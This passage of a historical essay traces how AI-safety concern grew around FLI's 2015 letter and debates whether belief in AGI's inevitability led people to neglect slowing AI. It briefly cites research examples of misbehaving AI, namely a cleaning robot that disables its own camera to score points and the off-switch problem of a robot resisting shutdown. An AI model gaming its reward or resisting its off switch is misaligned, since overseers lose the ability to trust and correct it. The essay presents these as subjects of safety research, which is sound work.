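Journalists also made the letter sound more certain than it was. On January 12, Statt (2015) wrote in CNET's *Artificial Intelligence Experts Sign Open Letter to Protect Mankind From Machines* that experts were preparing for "when -- not if -- machines become smarter than people." The letter contains no forecast, so the clearest early statement of the move from "whether" to "when" came from a reporter's summary of it.

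### Thirty years of the New York Times

If the celebrities had created public interest in AI, coverage should have been fairly flat until late 2014. Fast and Horvitz (2016) tested something close to this in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, using more than three million New York Times articles from January 1986 to mid-2016. They extracted the more than 8,000 paragraphs that contained "artificial intelligence," "AI" or "robot." Three paid online workers rated each paragraph for relevance to AI and for optimism or pessimism, and marked whether it expressed any of a list of hopes and fears.

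Coverage reached its lowest point in 1995 and began to rise sharply in late 2009, five years before Musk's warning and nearly three before Hinton's image recognition result. Fast and Horvitz say the cause is unclear, but they point out that the rise followed early successes with neural networks and a front-page story about the AAAI panel's meeting at Asilomar. The panel wanted to reassure the public, but the story may have contributed to the rise in interest.

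Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the thirty years, despite complaints about hysteria. But the share of AI articles mentioning a loss of control more than tripled from its 1980s level, and worries about jobs also rose sharply. Complaints that the field was making too little progress became less common. Fast and Horvitz then trained a program to recognise talk of losing control of AI and found a similar rise in Reddit comments from 2010 to 2015.

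The figures for particular fears are less reliable than the overall trend. Fast and Horvitz found only 231 mentions of losing control in three decades, fewer than eight a year. They counted a fear as present if even one of the three workers marked it. When they checked this rule on military uses of AI, about a fifth of the marked paragraphs did not express the concern. Requiring two votes would have removed those errors but missed 41 percent of the real cases. Yearly totals also can't separate a warning in December from a letter in January.

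Horvitz wasn't neutral, since he had commissioned the AAAI panel and signed FLI's letter. But he had little to gain from a finding that interest started rising in 2009. The early date is strong evidence that the celebrities joined a trend already under way, though they may well have sped it up.

### A letter for both sides

The warnings annoyed AI researchers. In December 2014 Etzioni answered Musk and Hawking in an essay excerpted in the University of Washington's *It's Time to Intelligently Discuss Artificial Intelligence* (2014). He wrote that the popular fear "equates intelligence with autonomy." He thought a program was no more likely to start pursuing its own purposes than a calculator was to make its own calculations, and he pointed out that the best software couldn't pass a fourth-grade science test.

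Etzioni could sign FLI's letter a month later without retracting these views, because the letter was about making AI robust and beneficial, and he already thought AI would benefit people. The word "beneficial" suited both people who wanted better medical software and people who wanted to keep a superintelligence from killing everyone. The drafters left out the word "safe," which would have sounded like an admission that AI was dangerous.

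Sceptics also had a positive reason to sign. Selman told *Popular Science* that the letter was meant to calm the hysteria in the press while raising nearer problems, such as a mortgage company's software violating an applicant's privacy. Krakovna said FLI had wanted to show that AI researchers were "a community of responsible people." They saw the letter partly as a reply to Musk, even though he had signed it too. That October, Thomas Dietterich, AAAI's president, and Horvitz were still responding to the "luminaries" in *Rise of Concerns About AI*.

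For people who feared superintelligence, the same text was a breakthrough because leading AI researchers had publicly endorsed a research programme that included the problem of superintelligence. Neither group had to mislead the other, since they agreed on what researchers should do next, though for different reasons.

The letter's meaning was unclear even at the time. The Popular Science reporter had presented it as proof that AI experts weren't worried about superintelligence. After Musk announced his $10 million donation, the reporter added a note admitting to having "underplayed FLI's interest" in the subject.

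FLI built its coalition partly from members of an earlier AAAI panel. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists the 25 people who served on that panel in 2008–09. Dietterich, Horvitz and Selman were near the top of FLI's letter, and Margaret Boden signed as well. David Parkes, Manuela Veloso, Michael Wellman and Selman all won FLI grants. Etzioni and Ng, who had also been members, became prominent sceptics. The panel had wanted to reassure the public, but its members later ended up on both sides of the debate, and FLI's achievement was to get some of them to publicly call for research.

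Such a broad coalition could ask only for things that every part of it would accept. More technical research was the obvious choice because it required no concessions from the sceptics, gave academics a chance at grants and let the DeepMind founders carry on with their work. A request to slow down would presumably have lost the support of all three groups. The need for agreement explains the turn to technical research at least as well as a belief that AGI was inevitable, which the signatories didn't have to share.

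### Agreement that may not have existed

Scott Alexander attended FLI's second conference, at Asilomar in January 2017. In *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* (Slate Star Codex, 2017), he described it as partly "a coming-out party for AI safety research." One popular talk was about breaking the taboo on the subject. The speaker mentioned a postdoc who had hidden his study of AI safety from his professor, and who later learned that the professor was studying it in secret too.

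Alexander thought the programme was cleverly arranged. The organisers scheduled several days on subjects such as autonomous weapons, biased algorithms and lost jobs, with an afternoon on superintelligence in the middle. Guests could tell their friends they had come for the other sessions. They heard prestigious people call for an end to the taboo, to applause, and then heard others talk about their grants. In Alexander's view, this created common knowledge that everyone considered alignment research valuable, "in a way not entirely constrained by whether any such agreement actually existed."

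Common knowledge means that everyone knows something, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. A simple model shows why it could matter more than anyone's private opinion. Suppose a sympathetic researcher gains *b* by working openly on AI safety, and colleagues who disapprove impose a cost of up to *c* in ridicule. If the researcher believes that a share *q* of colleagues is sympathetic, speaking up is worthwhile when

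b > c(1 − q), or q > 1 − b/c.

If *b* is 40 percent of *c*, the researcher needs to believe that more than 60 percent of colleagues are sympathetic. Suppose 70 percent are, but everybody guesses 20 percent because nobody talks about it. The sympathetic researchers all stay silent. A well-publicised letter that raises the guess to 70 percent would let them all speak, without changing anyone's mind about AI. The letter would work just as well if only 30 percent were sympathetic and it made the figure look like 70.

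In Grace's 2016 survey, most respondents called the alignment problem important, but most also thought other problems in AI were more valuable to work on. This suggests real sympathy for the concern, but less enthusiasm than the signatures might have implied.

Alexander was writing half jokingly about a conference he enjoyed, not the one in Puerto Rico. The Puerto Rico meeting was smaller and closed to the press, so most of the common knowledge in 2015 must have come from the letter, which anyone could read and thousands signed. His account of the mechanism still fits the evidence better than the idea that a weekend of argument converted the field.

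### Where the histories disagree

People in the field tend to describe 2015 as the year it matured. Burden and colleagues divide its history into an age of speculation, a period of more formal work after 2000, and a modern era beginning shortly after *Superintelligence*, when it became an academic discipline. Belfield calls the Puerto Rico conference "a landmark event" and argues that the activism of 2015 helped set the terms governments later used in their ethical principles. Belfield worked at CSER, so this is partly an account of colleagues' success.

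Belfield analyses AI researchers as an "epistemic community," a network of experts who share a policy goal, standards of evidence and beliefs about how their subject works. Such networks tend to be most persuasive when an issue is new and uncertain, when they can reach decision-makers, and when they start before politicians have chosen sides, all of which were true of AI in 2015.

Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues use the same term for a narrower group. They contributed to an issue of the journal First Monday that Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, discusses with some of those involved. In their account the community consists of people drawn together by effective altruism (a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources), longtermism and the study of existential risk. They examined four places where it forms and spreads its ideas:

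- web forums and career advice
- forecasts of AI progress
- research papers on AI safety
- prize competitions

Researchers found that recruiting people and producing knowledge reinforced each other. A student might read *Superintelligence*, join a forum, take career advice there, get a job at an AI company and then write papers for the same forum. The ideas spread as members moved into companies, universities and policy organisations.

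Ahmed and colleagues' study describes well how a small field sustains itself and chooses its problems, and it helps to explain why a technical agenda lasted once donors had funded it. It explains much less about January 2015. The study dates the ideas' arrival in the mainstream to 2022, when the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried was giving large sums to support them. It also focuses on a distinct community, so it largely leaves out people like Dietterich and LeCun, who signed FLI's letter but were not part of that community.

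Other evidence supports the critics on the date. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe." Naomi Saphra, a researcher at Harvard, compared their wariness to suspicion of someone "trying to recruit you to their religion." Both were remembering a period well after the Puerto Rico conference. If they are right, the events of 2015 made it respectable to sign a letter about AI safety, but for many academics, working on it became respectable only much later.

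In a later talk, *The Social Construction of AI as Existential Risk*, Galanos also points to a dispute within AI. Researchers who built systems from symbols and logic remembered earlier funding collapses and often criticised talk of existential risk. Neural network specialists had once avoided the term "AI" but returned to it as their methods succeeded. Hinton's later warnings fit this account, but the positions researchers took in 2015 fit it less well, since LeCun and Ng were neural network specialists and were as sceptical as anyone.

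### Without Puerto Rico

The change came in the mid-2010s because press interest in AI had been rising since 2009, deep learning had made AI look useful since 2012, and by early 2014 Google owned a company trying to build AGI. So much happened in one month because of FLI's organising.

Much of this change would probably have happened without the San Juan meeting. Stanford launched its One Hundred Year Study in autumn 2014, and *One-Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2014) traces it to the AAAI panel, not to FLI. One of the panel's three teams had already worked on speculative long-term outcomes, and another on law and ethics. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots began in 2013, and a series of workshops on fairness in machine learning began in December 2014. *Superintelligence* had already been published, and Altman and Musk would still have worried about Google. AI researchers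 would almost certainly still have been discussing the social effects of their work by 2017.

They might have discussed different things, however. The Stanford study covered a very broad range of subjects, and the fairness workshops dealt with harms that AI systems were already causing. Neither made alignment central. FLI put AGI in the same document as self-driving cars and persuaded the president of AAAI to sign it, and it's hard to see who else would have done that in 2015. MIRI lacked the standing, and Horvitz and his colleagues didn't share FLI's fears.

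Musk's money is the other big difference. He was already alarmed and would probably have spent something on AI safety anyway. But FLI gave him a list of respectable researchers who said they wanted to do the work, and a way to choose among them. Without that, he might have funded one or two existing institutes, or put everything into the laboratory he and Altman began discussing in May.

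## Whether the presumption of inevitability crowded out slowing or not building

Critics of the presumption of inevitability say that people who worried about advanced AI assumed someone would build it, and so never seriously tried to slow or prevent it. Defenders mostly agree that hardly anyone tried, but say this was for other reasons, which they consider good.

"Crowding out" implies that alignment took people and money that would otherwise have gone to slowing AI. In 2015 that can't have happened on a large scale, since the software verification specialists who won FLI grants would not otherwise have worked on arms control. More plausibly, donors, organisers and well-known researchers could have asked for restraint but chose not to, or never thought of it.

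### Grace's essay

Grace (2022), who won one of those grants, made the most detailed version of the charge in *Let's think about slowing down AI*. She wrote that people worried about extinction had historically "dismissed and ignored" the idea of actively slowing AI, though they did try not to speed it up. She cautioned that she had seen only her own part of a large community.

She parodied the conversation as she remembered it. Some people propose designing a godlike AI of perfect goodness. When others call this ambitious, they answer that it's important and that they are extremely smart. After fifteen years they give up. Somebody then suggests trying to stop the dangerous AI instead, and the first group objects that this would mean coordinating a lot of people and that they aren't delusional.

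Grace's strongest view was that people shouldn't hold alignment and slowing down AI to such different standards. Nobody knew how to align a superintelligence or how to get rival countries to slow down together. Researchers took the first problem as a reason to work harder, but many of the same people took the second as a reason to stop thinking about it. Grace wrote that if Eliezer Yudkowsky had taken that attitude toward alignment, he would have noticed the obstacles in 2005 and given up.

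The comparison is imperfect because a few dozen people can work on a mathematical problem without anyone's consent, whereas slowing AI means changing the behaviour of people who may not want to change, and a failed attempt could leave them hostile. But someone would have to make and check that argument, and Grace complained that people rarely did.

She used "slowing" to mean reducing the general rate of progress, moving effort from riskier kinds of AI to safer ones, or halting some kinds of work until developers could be confident the work was safe. She acknowledged that people studied parts of this under other names, such as differential progress, and that some planned to coordinate a slowdown later. But she thought they were neglecting the option of openly trying to slow AI now.

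Grace had collected more than a dozen reasons for not doing so. These are some of the main ones, apart from the fear of losing a race:

| Reason for not slowing AI | Grace's answer |
|---|---|
| It would buy only a few years | Those years allow more safety research, and politics and public opinion can change quickly |
| Nobody could persuade enough people | The median machine learning researcher already put the chance of extinction at 5 to 10 percent, and persuading the ten most relevant laboratory leaders might be enough |
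| Coordination would take something like a world government | People often converge without a treaty, because they have similar interests or because an activity becomes shameful |
| Regulators don't understand advanced AI | Ignorant regulation slows things down all the time, usually by accident |
| Research might never restart | Delays usually end, and she found this fear hard to understand |
| It would betray friends who work in AI | Those friends don't want to destroy the world either, and people outside the safety community could do the asking |

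Grace's answers are uneven. She admits that she has little evidence about the ten leaders, and her case that ordinary people are easy to persuade rests partly on chats with a makeup artist, her therapist and various drivers. Her answer about regulators is probably the weakest. Clumsy rules slow things down, but they might slow the careful developers most or hold up safety research, and then the extra time wouldn't add much safety. Her answer about short delays is stronger. If a few more years of preparation are worth nothing, it's hard to see why anyone was paying for preparation.

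She also suspected some less respectable motives. Some people hoped advanced AI would arrive in time to save them from dying. Others disliked being on the same side as the Luddites, or thought building a mind was too interesting to oppose, much as Hinton had told Bostrom in 2015. People also apparently associated the phrase "slow down AI" with terrorism, while Grace meant measures such as laboratories agreeing on when to pause or governments limiting the supply of chips. People could have any of these motives without believing that AGI was inevitable.

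But Grace did blame a belief in inevitability too. She thought people seemed to imagine technology as a path the world must follow, so that leaving it would be "both futile and extreme." Besides the usual cases of deliberate restraint, she pointed to how slowly people pursue even very valuable inventions. In 1928 Alexander Fleming noticed what mould did to bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939. She also suspected that people treat any force as either zero or unlimited, and so conclude that if they can't stall AI forever, they can't usefully stall it at all. Bostrom's completion conjecture is easy to misuse in the same way, by taking a claim that a technology will eventually be developed to mean that it can't be delayed now.

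### When a rival is a reason to build

Grace took the most trouble over the objection that if careful people slow down, careless people will win. She compared three games in which two developers each decide whether to build, and building costs 1. In an ordinary arms race, a developer who builds alone takes everything the other has, which is worth 10. In a "suicide race," if either of them builds, both lose 10. In the third game, building leads to disaster half the time and to an ordinary arms race otherwise. One developer's payoffs are as follows:

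| Choices | Arms race | Suicide race | 50% chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build while the rival refrains | 9 | −11 | −1 |
| Refrain while the rival refrains | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Build while the rival builds | −1 | −11 | −6 |
| Refrain while the rival builds | −10 | −10 | −10 |

Whatever the rival does, it is better to build in the arms race and to refrain in the suicide race. In the third game, the best choice is to copy the rival.

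Grace's payoffs also imply where one game turns into another. Let *p* be the chance of disaster if anyone builds. Building alone is worth

9(1 − p) − 11p = 9 − 20p,

so against a rival who refrains, it pays to build only if *p* is below 45 percent. Against a rival who builds, building is worth −1 − 10p and refraining is worth −10, so it pays to build until *p* reaches 90 percent.

Grace stresses that she made up the numbers, and that extinction is much worse than ten times the cost of the research. Making the disaster ten times worse lowers the first threshold to about 8 percent. The second stays at 90 percent because the model assumes that once one developer builds, the other building too doesn't make disaster more likely. Between 8 and 90 percent, a developer should build only if it expects its rival to build. Most serious estimates of AI risk that are high enough to worry anyone would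 fall in that range, where the presumption of inevitability determines whether a developer should build. If two developers both hold that presumption, both will build, and their expectations of each other will prove correct.

A real developer can also make disaster more likely by joining a race, which makes refraining look better than it does here. Grace tried a more elaborate model in which unaligned AGI had only a 7 percent chance of causing doom and a somewhat less trustworthy rival did no safety work. Half of one side's safety work would carry over to the other, but a side that put all its effort into safety had no chance of winning. Under her assumptions, the more trustworthy side should still put all its effort into safety, because making the rival half safe was worth more than a chance of winning unsafely. This is as much an argument for alignment research as for slowing down. She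 thought her models probably weren't very good, but were better than the intuition that one must always race.

### Alexander on antagonising the companies

Some of the objections on Grace's list came from Scott Alexander, who had agreed in 2015 that anyone demanding a ban on AI research was an idiot. By August 2022, the question he heard most often about AI safety was why its supporters didn't fight the AI companies. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, he likened AI safety to an imagined "fossil fuel community" in which Exxon and Greenpeace were equally beloved and attended the same parties.

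Alexander says that people worried about AI helped create the leading companies. Shane Legg wrote a doctoral thesis on superintelligence before co-founding DeepMind. OpenAI's founders presented the company as a way to keep AI safe. Former OpenAI safety researchers then founded Anthropic as a still safer alternative, and Alexander says most of the $580 million it raised came from people convinced by that pitch.

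A campaign to shame AI companies would therefore do the most harm to those that responded to it. If DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down, they would lose the lead to companies like Facebook, whose chief executive had called warnings about existential risk irresponsible. Government regulation might hold back all American companies equally, but not Chinese ones. Alexander asked whether his readers would prefer OpenAI to get superintelligence in 2040, Facebook in 2044, or China in 2048.

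All three of Alexander's options end with someone building superintelligence, so he seems to have presumed that it was coming. Most of his argument doesn't depend on that presumption, though, because it is about the danger of making enemies. The companies employed safety researchers, paid them well and gave them access to the latest models. Most other AI researchers were neutral or friendly toward safety work, and he worried that they might start to see its supporters the way Texas oilmen see environmentalists. The alignment researcher Steven Byrnes, whom Grace quotes, likewise predicted that regulation would fail and that AI researchers would end up regarding safety people as "enemies, morons, weirdos, Luddites, whatever."

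Alexander was open to less hostile ways of slowing AI, including rules that would let three large companies research AGI as long as they did it slowly. He also conceded Grace's main point four months before she published it. When he told people in AI policy that an agreement with China sounded really hard, they asked whether it was harder than the technical alignment problem, and he wrote, "Okay, fine, you win this one."

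### Inevitability as a habit and as a sales pitch

Other critics put more weight on how people talk about AI. In *What if we just…didn't build AGI?*, Sharpe wrote after a twelve-week course on AI safety that certain circles treated AGI's arrival "as axiomatic" and discussed only when it would come, how disruptive it would be and whether anyone could align it. While finishing the essay, Sharpe found a series of older posts that had already made much the same case for not building AGI. Evidently a student could still take a course on AI safety without coming across that idea as a serious option.

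On the Effective Altruism Forum, guneyulasturker asked what mistakes people had made in building the field of AI safety. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, answered that "possibilities have been mistaken for inevitabilities," which had placed problems in "a dangerously narrow frame." He thought researchers had assumed that any sufficiently capable AI would resemble an animal, with a single viewpoint and a drive to survive, and had neglected safer ways to organise intelligence. He was not directly attacking the presumption that someone will build AGI, but his criticism still bears on the choice to build, because people who can imagine only one kind of advanced AI see no options besides building that kind or building none.

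The journalist Garrison Lovely directly addressed the choice to build AGI in a 2025 Guardian article, whose opening he reprinted in his newsletter Obsolete. There he observes that when people ask whether anyone should build a technology that might kill everyone, the most common reply is that AGI is inevitable. He quotes Sam Altman, who consciously paraphrased Oppenheimer when he told the New York Times in 2019 that "technology happens because it is possible." Lovely answers that technology comes from deliberate human choices, which people have shaped before.

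Altman had privately told Musk much the same thing four years earlier, so his remark is evidence that the head of a leading laboratory consistently presented AI as unstoppable. But he had a laboratory to justify, and his statements can't show that safety researchers and their donors ignored slowing because they too thought AI was unstoppable.

The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, argued in 2025 that talk of AGI adds "a veneer of inevitability" to discussions of AI by implying that if one company doesn't build AGI, another will. In the institute's view, this gives governments an excuse to ignore the harms that existing systems cause, and gives companies a way to persuade investors to keep paying for data centres. It thinks people who warn of extinction contribute to this by making AI look all-powerful and encouraging the idea that the United States must keep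 it from China.

AI Now and Grace agree that people should contest the current course of AI. Grace wanted to slow AI because it might kill everyone, but AI Now considers that fear part of how AI is marketed.

O'Sullivan, in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, calls the process "the manufacture of inevitability" and connects it to alignment. He argues that when alignment became the central problem, people were assuming both that superhuman AI would exist and that the difficulty was "technical rather than political." Pueyo had objected to the second assumption in 2018. O'Sullivan also suggests that forecasts of AGI so often fall five to twenty years away because that is close enough to justify investment and far enough off to postpone accountability. Grba (2025) adds in *Insidious Imaginaries* that institutes studying the hazards of AI help the industry spread speculative claims.

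Companies can benefit from a belief they did not cause. Cade and Moravec wrote about machine intelligence as unavoidable decades before anyone had a product to sell. O'Sullivan's account of the forecasts also leaves out the decades after 1973, when few experts made any. His criticism fits the 2020s much better, when companies needed enormous investments and could describe a slowdown as surrender to a rival. It explains more about Altman and Musk in 2015 than about the professors who signed FLI's letter, many of whom thought AGI was remote.

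### The defenders' replies

Defenders can fairly say that some people did consider slowing AI and judged it infeasible. Sotala and Yampolskiy's review, published in December 2014, just before the money arrived, included regulation among the five approaches they found most promising for the medium term, along with confining an AGI and building one that only answers questions. For the long term they favoured two kinds of technical design. Eight months after the review, GiveWell summarised what a philanthropist could fund: technical research, research in law, ethics, economics and policy, and education. The summary doesn't include slowing AI, even as an option to reject.

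Yudkowsky gave a more definite argument in 2022, in passages that Grace quotes. He thought that if the leading developers all held back, others could build AGI about two years later, because chips were everywhere and algorithms kept improving. Restraint would then only postpone the deadline, unless people halted both hardware and software progress worldwide. He had considered slowing down, and he may have been right about weak agreements. But he was mainly ruling it out as a complete solution, while Grace was defending it as a partial one.

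It is hard to find anyone who, between 2015 and 2022, studied how a slowdown might work as persistently as MIRI studied alignment. When Alexander asked people in AI policy what the plan was, they told him that somebody else was probably working on it, or maybe it was a secret. Several people do seem to have considered a slowdown, but they wrote only a few pages about it.

A slowdown also had no political support in 2015, and the people best placed to build that support mostly decided not to try. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, wrote in 2016 that raising the profile of AI risk could lead to inaccurate media coverage and so increase the danger of "premature and/or counterproductive regulation." A commenter in a discussion of Ben Landau-Taylor's essay *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* recalls that worries about military use had mostly kept the community away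 from government until two or three years earlier. Landau-Taylor had argued that if officials ever believed in the power of AI, they would develop it for the military. Another commenter said this was the belief they most wished the community hadn't held ten years before, because without it the community might have tried something else.

Neither fear was silly. But a group that stays away from government can't find out whether anyone there would listen, so the neglect partly caused the lack of political support that is supposed to explain it. The autonomous weapons letter had already shown that thousands of AI researchers would sign a call for a ban they agreed with.

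The reply about less careful rivals depends on how much safer the careful developers are, and how much good a delay would do. Suppose that at any given date a careful developer would cause a catastrophe with probability *s* and a careless one with probability *r*, and that each year of preparation cuts everyone's risk by a fraction *k*. Losing the careful developer's lead in exchange for a delay of *d* years reduces the risk if

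r × (1 − k)^d < s.

If the careless developer is one and a half times as dangerous and each year of delay cuts the risk by 5 percent, the delay has to last about eight years to offset the extra danger. Alexander's four-year gap between OpenAI and Facebook would be too short. He said that he had made up the dates, and that a gap of thirty years might allow a revolution in alignment.

This objection works against a slowdown that only the careful companies join, but it is much weaker against one that binds everybody. Even a slowdown by the careful companies alone looked less harmful in 2015, when there were few serious competitors and the safety-minded companies did not yet have much of a lead. People worried about AI then helped to create that lead. Landau-Taylor notes that Jaan Tallinn, who paid for the Puerto Rico conference, had been an important early investor in DeepMind, and that Open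 Philanthropy directed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017. By 2022 Alexander could say that slowing down would sacrifice the most careful companies' lead, but his own side had spent years and a lot of money building it.

He later became less worried about China, at least when it came to safety rules. In Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, he concluded that their effect on the race was "too small to matter," and that it wasn't clear whether they helped or hurt. A long pause would obviously set America back more than safety rules, so this only partly answers his 2022 objection. But anyone who used China as an argument against all regulation would have been exaggerating.

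Some defenders worry that if research pauses while chips keep improving, developers could make a sudden leap when it resumes. If the computing power a dollar buys doubled every two years, developers would restart after a six-year pause with eight times as much for the same money. Grace took this kind of argument seriously. Building each system as soon as it becomes possible might keep progress smooth, so that no company gets far ahead and people better understand what they are dealing with. Safety research may also be more useful when researchers have more advanced systems to study, in which case it would be better to save any slowdown for later. She knew of no decisive analysis and thought the considerations could go either way.

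Limits on chips would largely answer the objection by keeping the unused computing power from building up, and Grace lists them among the ways to slow AI. The objection also explains little about 2015. GiveWell didn't include it among its reasons for being wary of regulation, and people seem to have relied on it more once AI companies were training very large systems.

The defenders' strongest argument is that alignment needed years of preparation. Hardly anyone was working on it full-time in 2014. If the amount of alignment work finished before AGI arrives is the number of researchers multiplied by the years available, n × T, then doubling *n* does as much good as doubling *T*. In 2015 a donor could double *n* by hiring a handful of people, which would antagonise nobody, whereas doubling *T* meant halving the speed of an entire industry. That is an excellent reason to have started with alignment,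 whether or not AGI is inevitable.

But it is not a reason to have stopped there. As the field grew, doubling it again became more expensive. And because *n* and *T* multiply, each extra year is worth more when more people are using it. Someone who believed that alignment needed decades should have been especially interested in gaining that time. Several people in the discussion of Landau-Taylor's essay say they want a slowdown for this reason, though one doubts that even a hundred years would be enough.

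### Three explanations for the neglect

There are three main explanations for why so few people worked on slowing AI before 2022. People may have believed that AGI was inevitable, kept quiet to preserve an alliance with AI companies and researchers, or sincerely judged that other work would do more good. Many probably had more than one reason. Anyone who thinks slowing is hopeless will also judge that other work does more good, so the third explanation is distinct only for people who thought slowing was possible and still preferred something else.

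Nick Beckstead, a philosopher at Open Philanthropy, is the clearest example. In *Differential Technological Development*, from 2015, he considered the worry that speeding up AI would leave too little time to make it safe. He weighed this against the help that advanced AI could give with other catastrophic risks. If AI came sooner and people survived it, the world would spend fewer years exposed to those other risks. He put estimates from participants at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks into a simple model, and found that faster AI "could easily result in reduced net exposure" to the most extreme risks. Bostrom had used similar reasoning to reach nearly the opposite conclusion.

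The model was crude, and Grace hadn't heard the argument much in recent years. But Beckstead can't have been relying on inevitability in any strong sense, since he was asking whether it would be good to change the timing of AI's arrival, and he doubted that slower was better.

Writing for GiveWell in 2016, Karnofsky gave a nontrivial probability that transformative AI would arrive within 20 years, but thought it "quite plausibly more than 100 years away." His biggest reservation about the cause was that working on such a distant technology could easily be futile. He supported it anyway, because he thought philanthropists were good at giving slow, steady support to young fields. Grace wanted people to show the same patience with efforts to slow AI. Karnofsky seems to have sincerely believed that regulation was more likely to do harm, but he was much more cautious about it than about the work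 he supported, where he accepted a high chance of failure.

The best evidence of a presumption of inevitability is still Altman's private email to Musk about whether anyone could stop AI. Yudkowsky's 2022 argument comes close, though he thought building AGI would be a disaster. Both are important in this history, but neither was deciding what FLI or Open Philanthropy would fund.

Alexander's essay is evidence that people avoided discussing slowing AI for tactical reasons, as is the mild wording FLI needed to get LeCun and Yudkowsky to sign the same letter. Grace also agreed with another writer that there had been "a quasi-taboo" on talking about slowing AI, which would be odd if everyone had openly considered the idea and rejected it. When she argued with people in person, they tended to move toward her view. That suggests some of them had never thought it through, although people who choose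 to discuss slowing AI with Grace may be unusually open to it.

The timing of the change counts against a belief in inevitability as the main cause. Calls to slow AI became much louder in 2022 and 2023, and the best known was FLI's pause letter of March 2023. By then more companies were racing, with far more money at stake, and AGI looked harder to stop than it had in 2015. If people had been holding back because they thought AGI was unstoppable, the race should have discouraged them further. The timing makes more sense if they had been waiting for a more receptive public, or if they only then thought the danger was close enough to speak out.

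Tactics and sincere judgement are harder to separate, because both predict this timing. Sharpe summarises arguments against an early pause from Carl Shulman, a longtime researcher on AI risk and one of Bostrom's co-authors on the race model. A pause does more good the closer developers are to AGI, and one that achieves nothing makes people less willing to try again. Demis Hassabis had said something similar about pausing as DeepMind approached superintelligence, as Alexander reports. Someone who believed this in 2015 would have kept quiet until later without any thought of offending anyone. (Sharpe points out that waiting has its own cost, since the industry will have more momentum by then, and a developer who breaks the agreement will have less distance left to cover.)

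Private records from 2015 to 2022 would help most in deciding whether people set aside slowing AI because of tactics, sincere judgement or a belief in inevitability. If tactics were the main reason, people should favour slowing more in their letters and grant memos than they did in public. If it was sincere judgement, their private and public reasons should match, and some memos should compare slowing with alignment research and explain why the writers preferred the latter. If it was a belief in inevitability, the writers should dismiss slowing as futile in a line or two, as Altman did. The emails from Musk's lawsuit are the only large collection of such records to become public, and they come from people who wanted to build AGI.

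It would also help to check whether researchers with no job, grant or friends at an AI company asked for a slowdown more often than others did. They had less to lose by asking, so they should have asked more often if tactics were holding everyone else back. Interviewers could also ask people active in 2015 whether they would have supported a slowdown that bound every developer equally and governments could enforce. People who say no had doubts about slowing itself, while those who say yes were probably worried about feasibility, rivals or offending their allies. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports no consensus among AI safety experts interviewed that year about the movement's mistakes. Some thought the movement had historically ignored policy, and others thought it had been wrong to advocate a pause.

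## How later agendas treated the choice to build

In 2015, most people organising around advanced AI prepared for it without asking whether anyone should build it. Researchers, companies and campaigners published most of their later plans, which show how long this approach lasted and who kept to it.

In June 2016 six researchers from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published "Concrete Problems in AI Safety," probably the best-known technical agenda of the period. Its lead author was Dario Amodei, who had helped Open Philanthropy read applications for the 2015 grants. The team described five ways a machine learning system could cause accidents, using an office cleaning robot as the example:

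- It knocks over a vase because going around would take longer.
- It switches off its own camera because it earns points for seeing no mess.
- It can't ask a person about every object it might throw away, so it has to guess.
- It experiments with a wet mop near an electrical outlet.
- It takes habits it learned in an office onto a factory floor, where they are dangerous.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) argued that people could discuss accidents productively without invoking extreme scenarios. Its omission of a moratorium proves little, because the topic would be out of place in a paper whose main example is a cleaning robot. But Amodei and his colleagues did make the technical half of the 2015 programme much easier for ordinary machine learning researchers to join, and nobody did the same for research on slowing AI.

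That August, Stuart Russell opened the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley with about $5.6 million from Open Philanthropy. One of its early results concerns the off switch. Suppose a robot is considering an action that is worth U to its owner, but it doesn't know U. Acting immediately is worth E[U] on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot lets the owner decide, and the owner allows the action only when U is positive, the result is worth

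E[max(U, 0)],

which is never less than either alternative. If the action has a 60 percent chance of being worth 10 and a 40 percent chance of being worth −10, acting immediately is worth 2 and letting the owner decide is worth 6. A robot that is unsure what people want therefore has a reason to leave its off switch alone, as long as its owner judges well. This is a neat answer to one of the long-term problems in the 2015 research priorities, but the switch is on a machine that somebody has already built.

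### Asilomar, 2017

The Future of Life Institute's 2017 conference at Asilomar came closer to discussing the choice to build. Its programme includes a session called "Superintelligence: Science or fiction?" The organisers repeated their question from Puerto Rico about what people could do now to make a good outcome more likely, and they asked one panel a new question, "What would we like to happen?"

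The panel's nine members included Musk, Bostrom, Russell and Hassabis. Tegmark asked each of them whether superintelligence was possible, whether it would happen and whether they wanted it to. They agreed almost unanimously on the first two, apart from a joke by Musk, and several hedged on the third. Everyone on stage thus expected superintelligence, but they had at least separated expecting it from wanting it. (Amodei and Nate Soares sat together on the next panel. By 2026 one of them ran an AI company and the other wanted governments to shut such companies' research down.)

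The attendees also agreed on 23 principles, keeping only those that at least 90 percent of them supported. CSER later counted more than 1,500 signatories. The principle on avoiding races was that teams developing AI should cooperate "to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards," which would make a race safer without ending it. The last principle was that superintelligence "should only be developed in the service of widely shared ethical ideals" and for the benefit of all humanity. Someone who took the word "only" literally would have to oppose any project that didn't meet this condition. But the attendees didn't name anyone to judge whether a project met it, and the Future of Life Institute hoped the principles would provide "aspirational goals."

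In August 2017 FLI put the question to the public. *Superintelligence survey* (Tegmark, 2017) reported answers from 14,866 people to questions that included "Do you want there to be superintelligent AI?" Tegmark, FLI's president, was promoting a book in which he argued that people shouldn't ask what will happen "as if the future is predetermined." He was publicly disputing the presumption that superintelligence was inevitable only two and a half years after the Puerto Rico conference, but he wanted people to discuss the choice and wasn't asking anyone to stop.

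### Conditions on building

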